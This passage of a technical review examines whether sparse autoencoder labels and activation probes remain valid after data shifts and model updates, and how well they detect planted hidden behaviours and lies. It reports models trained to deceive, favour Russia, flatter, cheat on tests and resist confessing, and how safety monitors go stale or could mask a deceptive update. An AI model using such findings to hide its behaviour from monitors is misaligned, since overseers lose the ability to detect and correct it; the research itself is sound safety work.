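| Pythia SAE | 1.54 / 1.69 / 1.43 | 1.68 / 1.85 / 1.86 | 1.68 / 1.95 / 1.89 |

GAE beat retraining in eleven of the twelve comparisons and trailed by 0.004 in the other, although its lead was small for SAEs. In all twelve, it also damaged the model's predictions less than retraining did. On a much larger public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, GAE raised the causal score on the misleading prompts only from 0.789 to 0.794.

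The scores are weaker evidence that new text had harmed the explanations in the first place. Without GAE, the GPT-2 transcoder scored 1.01 on familiar text, the Pythia transcoder 0.75 and the Pythia SAE 1.44. They scored higher on new text in seven of the nine comparisons. Scores on different prompts are only roughly comparable, but they show no general decline. GAE also raised scores on familiar text, for example from 0.75 to 0.82 for the Pythia transcoder, so some of its benefit has little to do with the change in text. Higher scores may not always be better either, since a score of 1.6 means that removing 32 features has a larger effect than removing all of them.

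Closing the gap does not by itself improve the causal score. For the GPT-2 transcoder on misleading prompts, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but also lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. The two steps together left a gap of 1.59 and gave the best score, 0.96. Reducing the gap is therefore a useful goal for a repair, but measuring it is a poor substitute for an intervention test.

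### Training on the model's own text

The opposite mismatch can occur when SAE training text contains material that the model never learned to handle. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that such text produces latents that reflect the text more than the model. They therefore had each model generate the SAE training text itself, starting from only the marker that opens a document, and trained SAEs on about 100 million tokens of it.

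To test the result, they counted "fake features", defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of the seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a lower rate of fake features than those trained on either of two web collections. The two exceptions were Pythia models, whose original training data closely resembled the web collections. But every SAE's rate was below 0.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.42% for the model's own text and 0.53% and 0.55% for the web collections, a difference of about 20 latents out of 16,384.

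Other results were mixed. Probes trained on reconstructions from these SAEs were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. The SAEs' features reappeared more often across random starts than features learned from instruction-following datasets, but less often than features learned from The Pile, one of the web collections, in all five models compared.

A fake-feature rate reveals little about validity on realistic new inputs, because users rarely send random tokens. "Garbled text" might also be an accurate label for a latent that fires on random tokens, and Cho and colleagues did not examine what individual latents meant. In comparisons by Lim and colleagues, this training method often brought little or no gain. On financial filings, for example, the Pythia transcoder scored 0.82 with it and 0.83 without it.

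### Image models away from familiar photographs

Developers of image models often reuse one general SAE for many purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, presented at ICML 2026, tests this practice on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. LoRA adapts a model, in this case to a new kind of image, by training small additions to its weights, which takes little compute. The study compares the original CLIP with a general SAE, the adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with an SAE retrained for the new kind of image.

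The general SAE became less reliable as the images grew less like ImageNet's photographs. Its reconstruction error rose, classification from its reconstructions became less accurate, and its latents became less selective for particular classes. Retraining the SAE reversed much of this decline. Adapting the model also changes its weights, which is a separate cause of failure, so these results do not measure the effect of new images alone.

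The study also found that scores based on a latent's strongest activations can be too high under such a shift. For example, the ten images that activate a latent most strongly might all show cats, even though the latent also fires weakly on half of all satellite photographs. The study's own score is lower for latents that fire this broadly.

Other work on image models is more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using SAE features were more accurate on unfamiliar images than classifiers using the original activations. However, a classifier can combine many latents and succeed even if their individual labels are wrong.

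A latent that does not activate on unfamiliar images may still be a poor detector of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a detector can avoid false alarms on new classes while missing many examples of the concept it is supposed to detect. A latent can also detect an unseen concept accurately while capturing only part of its meaning.

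### Whether the old labels still apply

Most of these studies measure reconstruction, classification or causal effect, and few check whether labels are still right. This matters for GAE, which changes a latent's direction but leaves the encoder alone. A label that describes when the latent fires is therefore exactly as right or wrong on the new text as it was before the repair. If a latent labelled "refund request" misses requests in Russian, it will still miss them afterward. A description of what the latent does to the output may become wrong, because that effect depends on the direction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that meanings or causal effects stay the same.

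In one example, GPT-2 predicts the word "American". With the old directions, three active features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. With the new directions, the same features at the same strengths favoured nationalities by 1.39. The researchers chose these features by their effect after the repair, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect that choice. The example also shows that GAE can reverse what a feature appears to do.

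Lim and colleagues ran a fairer check by choosing three features for each of three concepts (nationalities, first names and professions) before the repair. On new prompts, the features' direct effects kept the same sign in 93% to 96% of cases, and the old and new effects correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. These results are encouraging, but they cover nine of the transcoder's 24,576 features, all of which had clear effects on particular words. The repair may be less reliable for rare features. If a feature never fires in the sample of new activations, the refit has no information about it, so the rotation alone determines its direction. For this model and financial filings, the rotation places every direction in a space of only four dimensions.

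Labels can fail on new text even when researchers don't change the dictionary. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes an early case in the language model BERT. In one collection of text, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 seemed to concern the meanings of song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. The model was the same each time, and many other neurons behaved similarly.

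In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested SAE labels across languages. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the meaning. The features that fired on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings overlapped by 39% on average, compared with 13% for a random baseline, so some features seem to follow meaning across languages. But features whose labels described a meaning failed to fire on it up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A more accurate label would name the language as well as the concept.

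Safety-related features have the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which a "refusal" feature found in chat conversations failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

The dictionary sometimes contains a suitable feature that the usual search misses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable from the information given. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to search an SAE with about 131,000 latents. The best features were about 80% accurate on questions of the same kind, compared with about 90% for a probe. Several also worked well on equations, where a problem is unanswerable if it uses an undefined variable, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe was also unreliable, doing badly on questions about celebrities'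 ages.

At an earlier layer, the same SAE family had good features for the equations, the yes-or-no questions and the celebrity questions, but the reading-comprehension search had not selected them. Combining more of the selected features improved accuracy on reading comprehension but did not beat the best single feature on other data. A researcher who wants one "answerable" label to cover all these cases therefore needs to search with several kinds of question, then test the chosen feature on a kind the search did not use.

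## Validity after the model is updated

Developers often fine-tune a released model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), compress it to make it cheaper to run, or train it with reinforcement learning. But researchers usually train and label an SAE only once, because repeating the work for every version is expensive. Suppose a company labels a latent "refund request" in its customer-service model in March and fine-tunes the model in June. The latent keeps its direction and label, but it is now computed from the activations of a model on which nobody has tested it.

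The June activations may contain directions that the dictionary lacks, or the old directions may appear in new circumstances. Reconstruction error can reveal the first problem but not the second.

### From base models to chat models

The earliest results suggested that an SAE could remain useful after its model was updated. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on both versions of several small models, then swapped the SAEs. For Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, the base model's SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, except on fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually large. The swap failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. The usual explanation for the successes was that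 the base and chat models had very similar activations.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models' activations for web text, with 65,536 latents and 100 active at a time. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. The total loss was about 9% compared with SAEs trained on the chat models themselves, so most of it came from the change of text.

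They then ran both versions of each model on the same web text and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The SAE's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two versions' activations, so it captured much of what was specific to the chat model. However, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 10% to 50%, measured as the number active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If each version had 100 active latents, this would mean they shared about 18 to 67.

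Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through feature drift, by putting existing features to new uses. This can make labels misleading. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular directions, $a$ for "legal threat" and $c$ for "angry customer". In March, an angry letter that contains no threat produces the activation $c$. The company then trains the model to pass both legal threats and angry letters to a manager, and in June the same letter produces $a + c$. The dictionary rebuilds both activations perfectly, but the "legal threat" latent now fires on a letter without a threat, so "letter for a manager" would be a better label.

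Galichin and colleagues found that some latents in Gemma-2-2B were mostly inactive on harmful requests in the base model but fired on them in the chat model. Interventions confirmed that these latents helped control whether the chat model refused. Labels written for the base model would omit this role.

Overlap can be low even if some of the affected latents kept their meaning, because a small change in an activation can push a TopK latent below the cutoff, as Huang and colleagues found with paraphrases. The 10–50% figure also describes only the tokens whose activations had changed most.

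### Following one dictionary through training

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the chat model Gemma 3 1B on example answers for four tasks. As training progressed, Chopra compared the copies' activations and latents with the original model's on held-out examples, using unchanged SAEs from the public Gemma Scope 2 collection. The table shows average cosine similarities at layers 7, 13 and 22 (of 26) after 2,000 training examples, or 50 for tool use.

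| Training task | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

Activations can stay this similar while latents change if a large part of each activation is the same for every token. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is

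$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

If the SAE's offset accounts for the constant 10, the latents represent only the last two numbers, and the similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. High similarity between activations is therefore poor evidence that the old labels still apply.

The latents changed early in training. On logical inference, their similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. Chopra also used existing labels to classify the features that changed most during training, and found some unrelated to the task. But this analysis assumes that the old labels still fit. A feature whose old label seems unrelated to the new task may have acquired a role in it.

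In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so each latent had the same direction at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the overlap with the original set of active latents had fallen to 0.716, which means that about 27 of the 32 latents active at a time stayed the same. The unexplained variance had risen only from 0.521 to 0.539.

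The change was concentrated in the late layers. The latents that grew stronger mostly marked operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, while some that represented the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps. The changes were small, but when Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%).

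The SAE's training data included the later checkpoints, so this experiment does not show that an older dictionary would still work after reinforcement learning. The SAE also left about half of the variance unexplained, so it could have missed other changes. The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning disturbs features less than supervised fine-tuning either, because Chopra used a different model and measure. When Du and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning algorithms, the changes in the latents had an average rank correlation of only 0.42. A feature that was stable in one training run may therefore drift in the next.

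### Compression

Developers try to compress a model without changing its behaviour, so its features might survive compression. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, simple rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 0.1 and turns a weight of 0.24 into 0.2. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes about 0.243.

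In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B on 500,000 tokens before and after rounding and passed both sets of activations through the same Gemma Scope SAE. A latent "survived" if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. The table covers the 7,144 latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

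| Bits per weight | Latents that survived | Correlation below 0.5 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model seemed to improve even though 19% of the latents did not survive. The procedure did not cause these losses, because all latents survived when an uncompressed model was compared with itself. At 6 bits, all the latents that did not survive still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded but not destroyed them.

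The exact survival rates depend on the cutoff. For Pythia-70M, the other model in the study, 80% of latents survived 6-bit rounding at a cutoff of 0.8, but only 44% did at 0.95. The uncompressed Gemma model had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with a longer context. Both values are suspiciously high for a working model of this size, so its apparent improvement at 7 bits is weak evidence. Developers often use more careful quantization methods, which may do less damage.

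Latents with high peak activations were the most likely to survive compression. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. A developer can measure these peaks before compressing the model and check the latents with the lowest peaks first.

Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that the original model's SAE performs about as well on the pruned model as an SAE trained on the pruned model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similar result for Wanda, a pruning method that considers typical inputs when choosing which weights to remove. After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a public SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance, down from 98.9%.

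However, the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could barely predict text. Borobia and colleagues suggest that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned this way, at least up to moderate levels. The figures support a much narrower conclusion, that the SAE could rebuild the activations of a model that had largely stopped working.

They also trained new SAEs on the pruned model, and only 31% of the original features had a match. Even this figure depends on giving both SAEs the same random start, because SAEs with different starts matched on only 1–4% of features when trained on the same model. Rare features survived best: 65% of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 0.6% of the most common fifth. Ablating the best-matched features changed the output about as much as ablating the worst-matched ones, so a feature's survival doesn't show how much the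 model relies on it.

### Stale monitors

The largest study of monitoring after updates uses probes rather than SAE features. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and, for the refusal monitor, unsafe requests among safe ones that sounded unsafe.

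Duan tested five forms of quantization and seven forms of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used either LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. With six layers and five random seeds per probe, there were 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and seed. Every probe in the analysis had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update.

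| Update | Combinations | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The number of combinations makes the evidence look broader than it is. Merging LoRA's additions into the weights barely changes the model, and the main results rest on only four separate fine-tuning runs per model. The five versions of each probe were also trained on overlapping samples. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages may differ in other training runs. QLoRA also may not be inherently worse than LoRA, because its figure covers only safety training, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training.

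Updates weakened some monitors much more often than others. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. The figure for personal information may be high partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove such information from text. The practical loss can also be larger than one would expect from the fall in AUC. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the share of true cases detected by the median personal-information probe fell by 14 percentage points after an update.

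### Repairing a stale probe

A probe can go stale even though the model still contains the information it detected. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), and a probe outputs the first number. An update then rotates the activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now outputs zero for both, so its AUC drops to 0.5, but a new probe that outputs the second number would separate them perfectly. Duan found that real probes mostly follow this pattern. In 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

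Retraining needs labelled examples, so Duan also tried a cheaper repair. It runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ back to the old one:

$$A\,h' \approx h$$

The original probe then reads $A\,h'$. In the example, the right matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (0, 1) back into (1, 0).

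Duan tested this on 216 combinations and repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring a repair to recover only half of the lost AUC, but the typical result was much better. For personal information, the repaired probes had an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Mismatching the pairs of activations made performance much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

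The repair is best suited to properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains personal information, because these stay the same when the model changes. It is less suited to monitoring the model's own intentions. If an update makes a model willing to deceive users, a matrix that makes its activations resemble the old model's could hide the change the monitor is supposed to detect. A developer would need labelled examples of the new model's behaviour to rule this out.

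Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. For a family of updates the predictor was not trained on, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unseen model, the predictor's advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64). Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

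### What the probe results imply for SAE features

An SAE latent also reads activations along a fixed direction, so the kind of rotation that makes a probe stale can make a latent stale too. The good results for quantization are harder to extend to SAE features, because AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. A drop of 0.3 in every score would leave AUC unchanged, but the same drop would stop a latent whose usual value is 0.2 from firing.

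In Duan's two studies, probes rarely lost much AUC even when quantization reduced the weights to 4 bits, but only 12% of Gemma-2-2B's latents survived 4-bit rounding. The comparison is imperfect, because the probe study used more careful quantization and a correlation of 0.9 is a strict standard for survival. Even so, a probe that still works after compression is not good evidence that the labels of individual latents still hold.

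The repair might also work for latents, since an SAE could take the realigned activations as input, but Duan tested it only on probes. The SAE studies measured reconstruction, overlap and correlation, which do not directly show whether a label predicts when a latent fires as well after an update as before.

### Portable monitors

Another approach is to build a monitor that depends less on one model's activation space. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its distances from a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long list $g(x)$ and calculate the angle between this list and the corresponding list for each anchor $a_i$:

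$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

A probe then takes these angles as input instead of the activations. Two models with different numbers of layers and dimensions produce the same number of angles, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. The new model only has to process the anchors, which need no new labels.

On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of a similar probe trained on the new model. For predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, for example, the AUC was 0.780 after transfer and 0.818 for a probe trained on the new model. But some transfers failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same kind of transferred probe had an AUC of only 0.524, even though the information was present in the model, since a probe trained on it reached 0.787.

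Bakker and Louizos also tested these probes after updates to the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using the dataset behind Duan's refusal monitor. After LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals, AUC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for probes that used anchors and several layers.

The anchors may not be the main reason for this robustness. On the larger model, anchor probes that read only one layer lost more performance than ordinary probes, so combining layers seems to matter. The ordinary probes also read one layer at a time, so it is unclear how much the anchors added. Reprocessing the anchors with the updated model should have helped if the update had moved all activations together, but it brought no consistent benefit.

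The ordinary probes' losses also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of monitors by stability. The refusal monitor was the most stable of Duan's four, but ordinary probes on the same dataset lost about 0.05 or more in every fine-tuning condition that Bakker and Louizos tried. Developers should test a monitor even if a similar one survived someone else's update.

### Which updates should trigger revalidation

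Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and making cheap spot checks after quantization. The results for SAE features call for a stricter rule after compression:

| Update | Probes | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | Spot check | Compare the latents' values before and after |
| Quantization below 8 bits | Spot check | Retest the label of every latent in use |
| Pruning | Retest | Retest the label of every latent in use |
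| Supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA | Retest, then realign or retrain if needed | Retest labels and causal effects |
| Reinforcement learning | Retest, then realign or retrain if needed | Retest labels and causal effects, late layers first |

Retesting probes after pruning or reinforcement learning is a precaution, because Duan's monitor study covered neither. Even a short training run warrants the tests, because latents had changed substantially after 400 examples in Chopra's experiment and within 50 steps in Du and colleagues' experiment.

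A developer can limit retesting by saving a set of prompts, running the old and new models on them, and comparing the values of the latents that a monitor or safety claim relies on. If a latent's values have changed, its label needs new tests on the updated model, including hard negatives. Unchanged values are reassuring only for prompts like the saved ones, so the set should include the rare cases that the monitor is meant to catch. If the claim is that the model uses the feature, the developer also has to repeat the intervention, because later layers may have changed even if the latent's values have not.

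## Trials on models with hidden behaviours and known lies

Nobody knows a real model's true features, but researchers can decide in advance how a model will behave. They might train it to favour one country's interests, or put it in a situation where it will probably lie. They then test whether an explanation of the model's internals helps someone discover the behaviour. Researchers can check that person's conclusion about the behaviour but can't check the features themselves, so a trial could fail because of the dictionary, the labels or the investigator.

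Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, and a search for the behaviour an auditing game. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective using tools that included SAE features. Many planted behaviours also show up in ordinary conversation, so the useful measure of a tool is its uplift, or how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

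### Deception features during a lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, got models to lie using a scenario adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented transcript of six rounds in which it is secretly the leader of the Fascist team. The other players demand to know its team, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. A law in the game forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon offenders. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

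The researchers then checked Gemma Scope features whose automatic labels mentioned deception or a related concept. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only the "secrecy in interactions" feature activated reliably.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. They tried more than 100 deception-related features, but the model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Steering with a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

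Misleading labels could explain much of why features labelled as deception did not fire when players lied. Many of the passages used to label a feature may be about deception without being deceptive, such as news reports and spy novels. A feature that fires on descriptions of betrayal would not be expected to fire when a player falsely writes "I am a Liberal". Its label correctly describes a topic and misleads only readers who expect the feature to detect lies.

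The dictionary may also lack a feature for the model's own lying, or split it across many latents. The steering results don't settle this, because DeLeeuw and colleagues observed the inactive features in Gemma but steered Llama. If the Llama features were inactive too, switching them off would have changed nothing.

The evidence is also limited. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A stronger test would compare lies with true answers to the same question, such as those from a player who really is a Liberal. This would show whether the feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" fires because the model is lying or only because the game involves secret roles.

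In the same study, the researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared average SAE activations when it made the trade and when it refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "financial trading transactions", so these features may only distinguish responses that contain a trade order from those that don't. A plot of clusters also doesn't show how well a detector would work on new prompts.

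### SAE features against plain probes

A more direct way to test whether SAE features contain information about lying is to train a detector on many of them at once and compare it with a probe on the raw activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, did this with DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. According to the assistant's instructions, the app recommended unsuitable content to children. In the deceptive answer, the assistant denies any incident.

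The plain probe used Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of each answer and had an AUC of 0.993. For the SAE detector, the researchers selected 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit" and trained the same type of classifier on them. Its AUC was 0.903. Given a random lie and a random truthful answer, the probe ranks them in the wrong order 0.7% of the time and the SAE detector 9.7% of the time. The probe also did clearly better with only 300 training examples, although preselected features might be expected to help when examples are scarce.

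This comparison tests the labels as well as the features, because the SAE detector could use only features found by a keyword search of their labels. An AUC of 0.903 still shows that these features together carry considerable information about the lies. Measuring how much the labels contributed would require a control with 1,598 randomly chosen features.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-27B, without selecting them by label. They trained probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUC of the simplest probe on raw activations and on SAE features. The last column shows the AUC of a reference probe that was trained on half of each test set and used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

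| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Reference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, made on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The near-tie between raw activations and SAE features is weak evidence for SAEs, because any two detectors that perform near chance will score similarly. The reference probe shows that information about the lies was available, so the main problem seems to be that a detector trained on one kind of lie does not transfer to another. For the last kind, both detectors tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. Reversing their output would help, but a user would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know this.

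In 2025, a broad comparison by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues and a set of experiments by Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found no consistent advantage for SAE features over plain probes.

The case for SAEs is stronger when an investigator doesn't know what behaviour to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, but an investigator can read through a list of active SAE features without any.

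### Fourteen hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the discovery of hidden behaviours on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The milder training had models imitate evasive answers, and the stricter training also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two kinds of training material and the two levels of training against confession gives 56 models.

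The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box. In the most successful one, another language model wrote many openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised success to 58.0% overall and to 86.6% on the document-trained models with milder training against confession. Those models had learned from documents about their behaviour, so continuing a document is a natural way to bring it out.

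The five white-box tools were SAE features, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation) and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next words. On the document-trained models with milder training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the conversation-trained models with the same training, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter training, success was nearly 4 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

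The rise to 46.9% is an average over tools that performed very differently. Steering towards honesty lowered success by 11 points on these models, partly because it made them admit to faults they did not have. SAEs and the logit lens helped little. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering must therefore account for most of the gain.

SAE features did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On the document-trained model with milder training, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about specific policies. However, the agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

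The investigator agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE results included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with black-box evidence. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features, so these results don't set a limit on what SAEs can reveal.

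### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

A tool can also seem useful because it prompts a model to explain itself, even if it reveals nothing about the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how models were trained to explain themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no using a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a situation and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might depend only on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. One third of the models were trained to state their true rule, one third to state a false rule based on other facts, and one third received no training in explanation.

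The investigator sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and has to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information listed, then

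$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already reveal. If the tool only repeats the model's statements, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help. If $I$ is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

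The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about 2 points. The gradient methods here score each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refined version of them.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
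| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

When the model's own explanation was truthful, it was the best guide. Otherwise, the gradient methods helped by 3 to 5 points, while SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

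To find out why, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score the facts in the input, then checked how well the scores separated the facts that the rule used from the rest. Scores from the gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79, whereas scores from SAE features were at chance. An input that mentions logging can activate features about logging even if the decision doesn't depend on logging.

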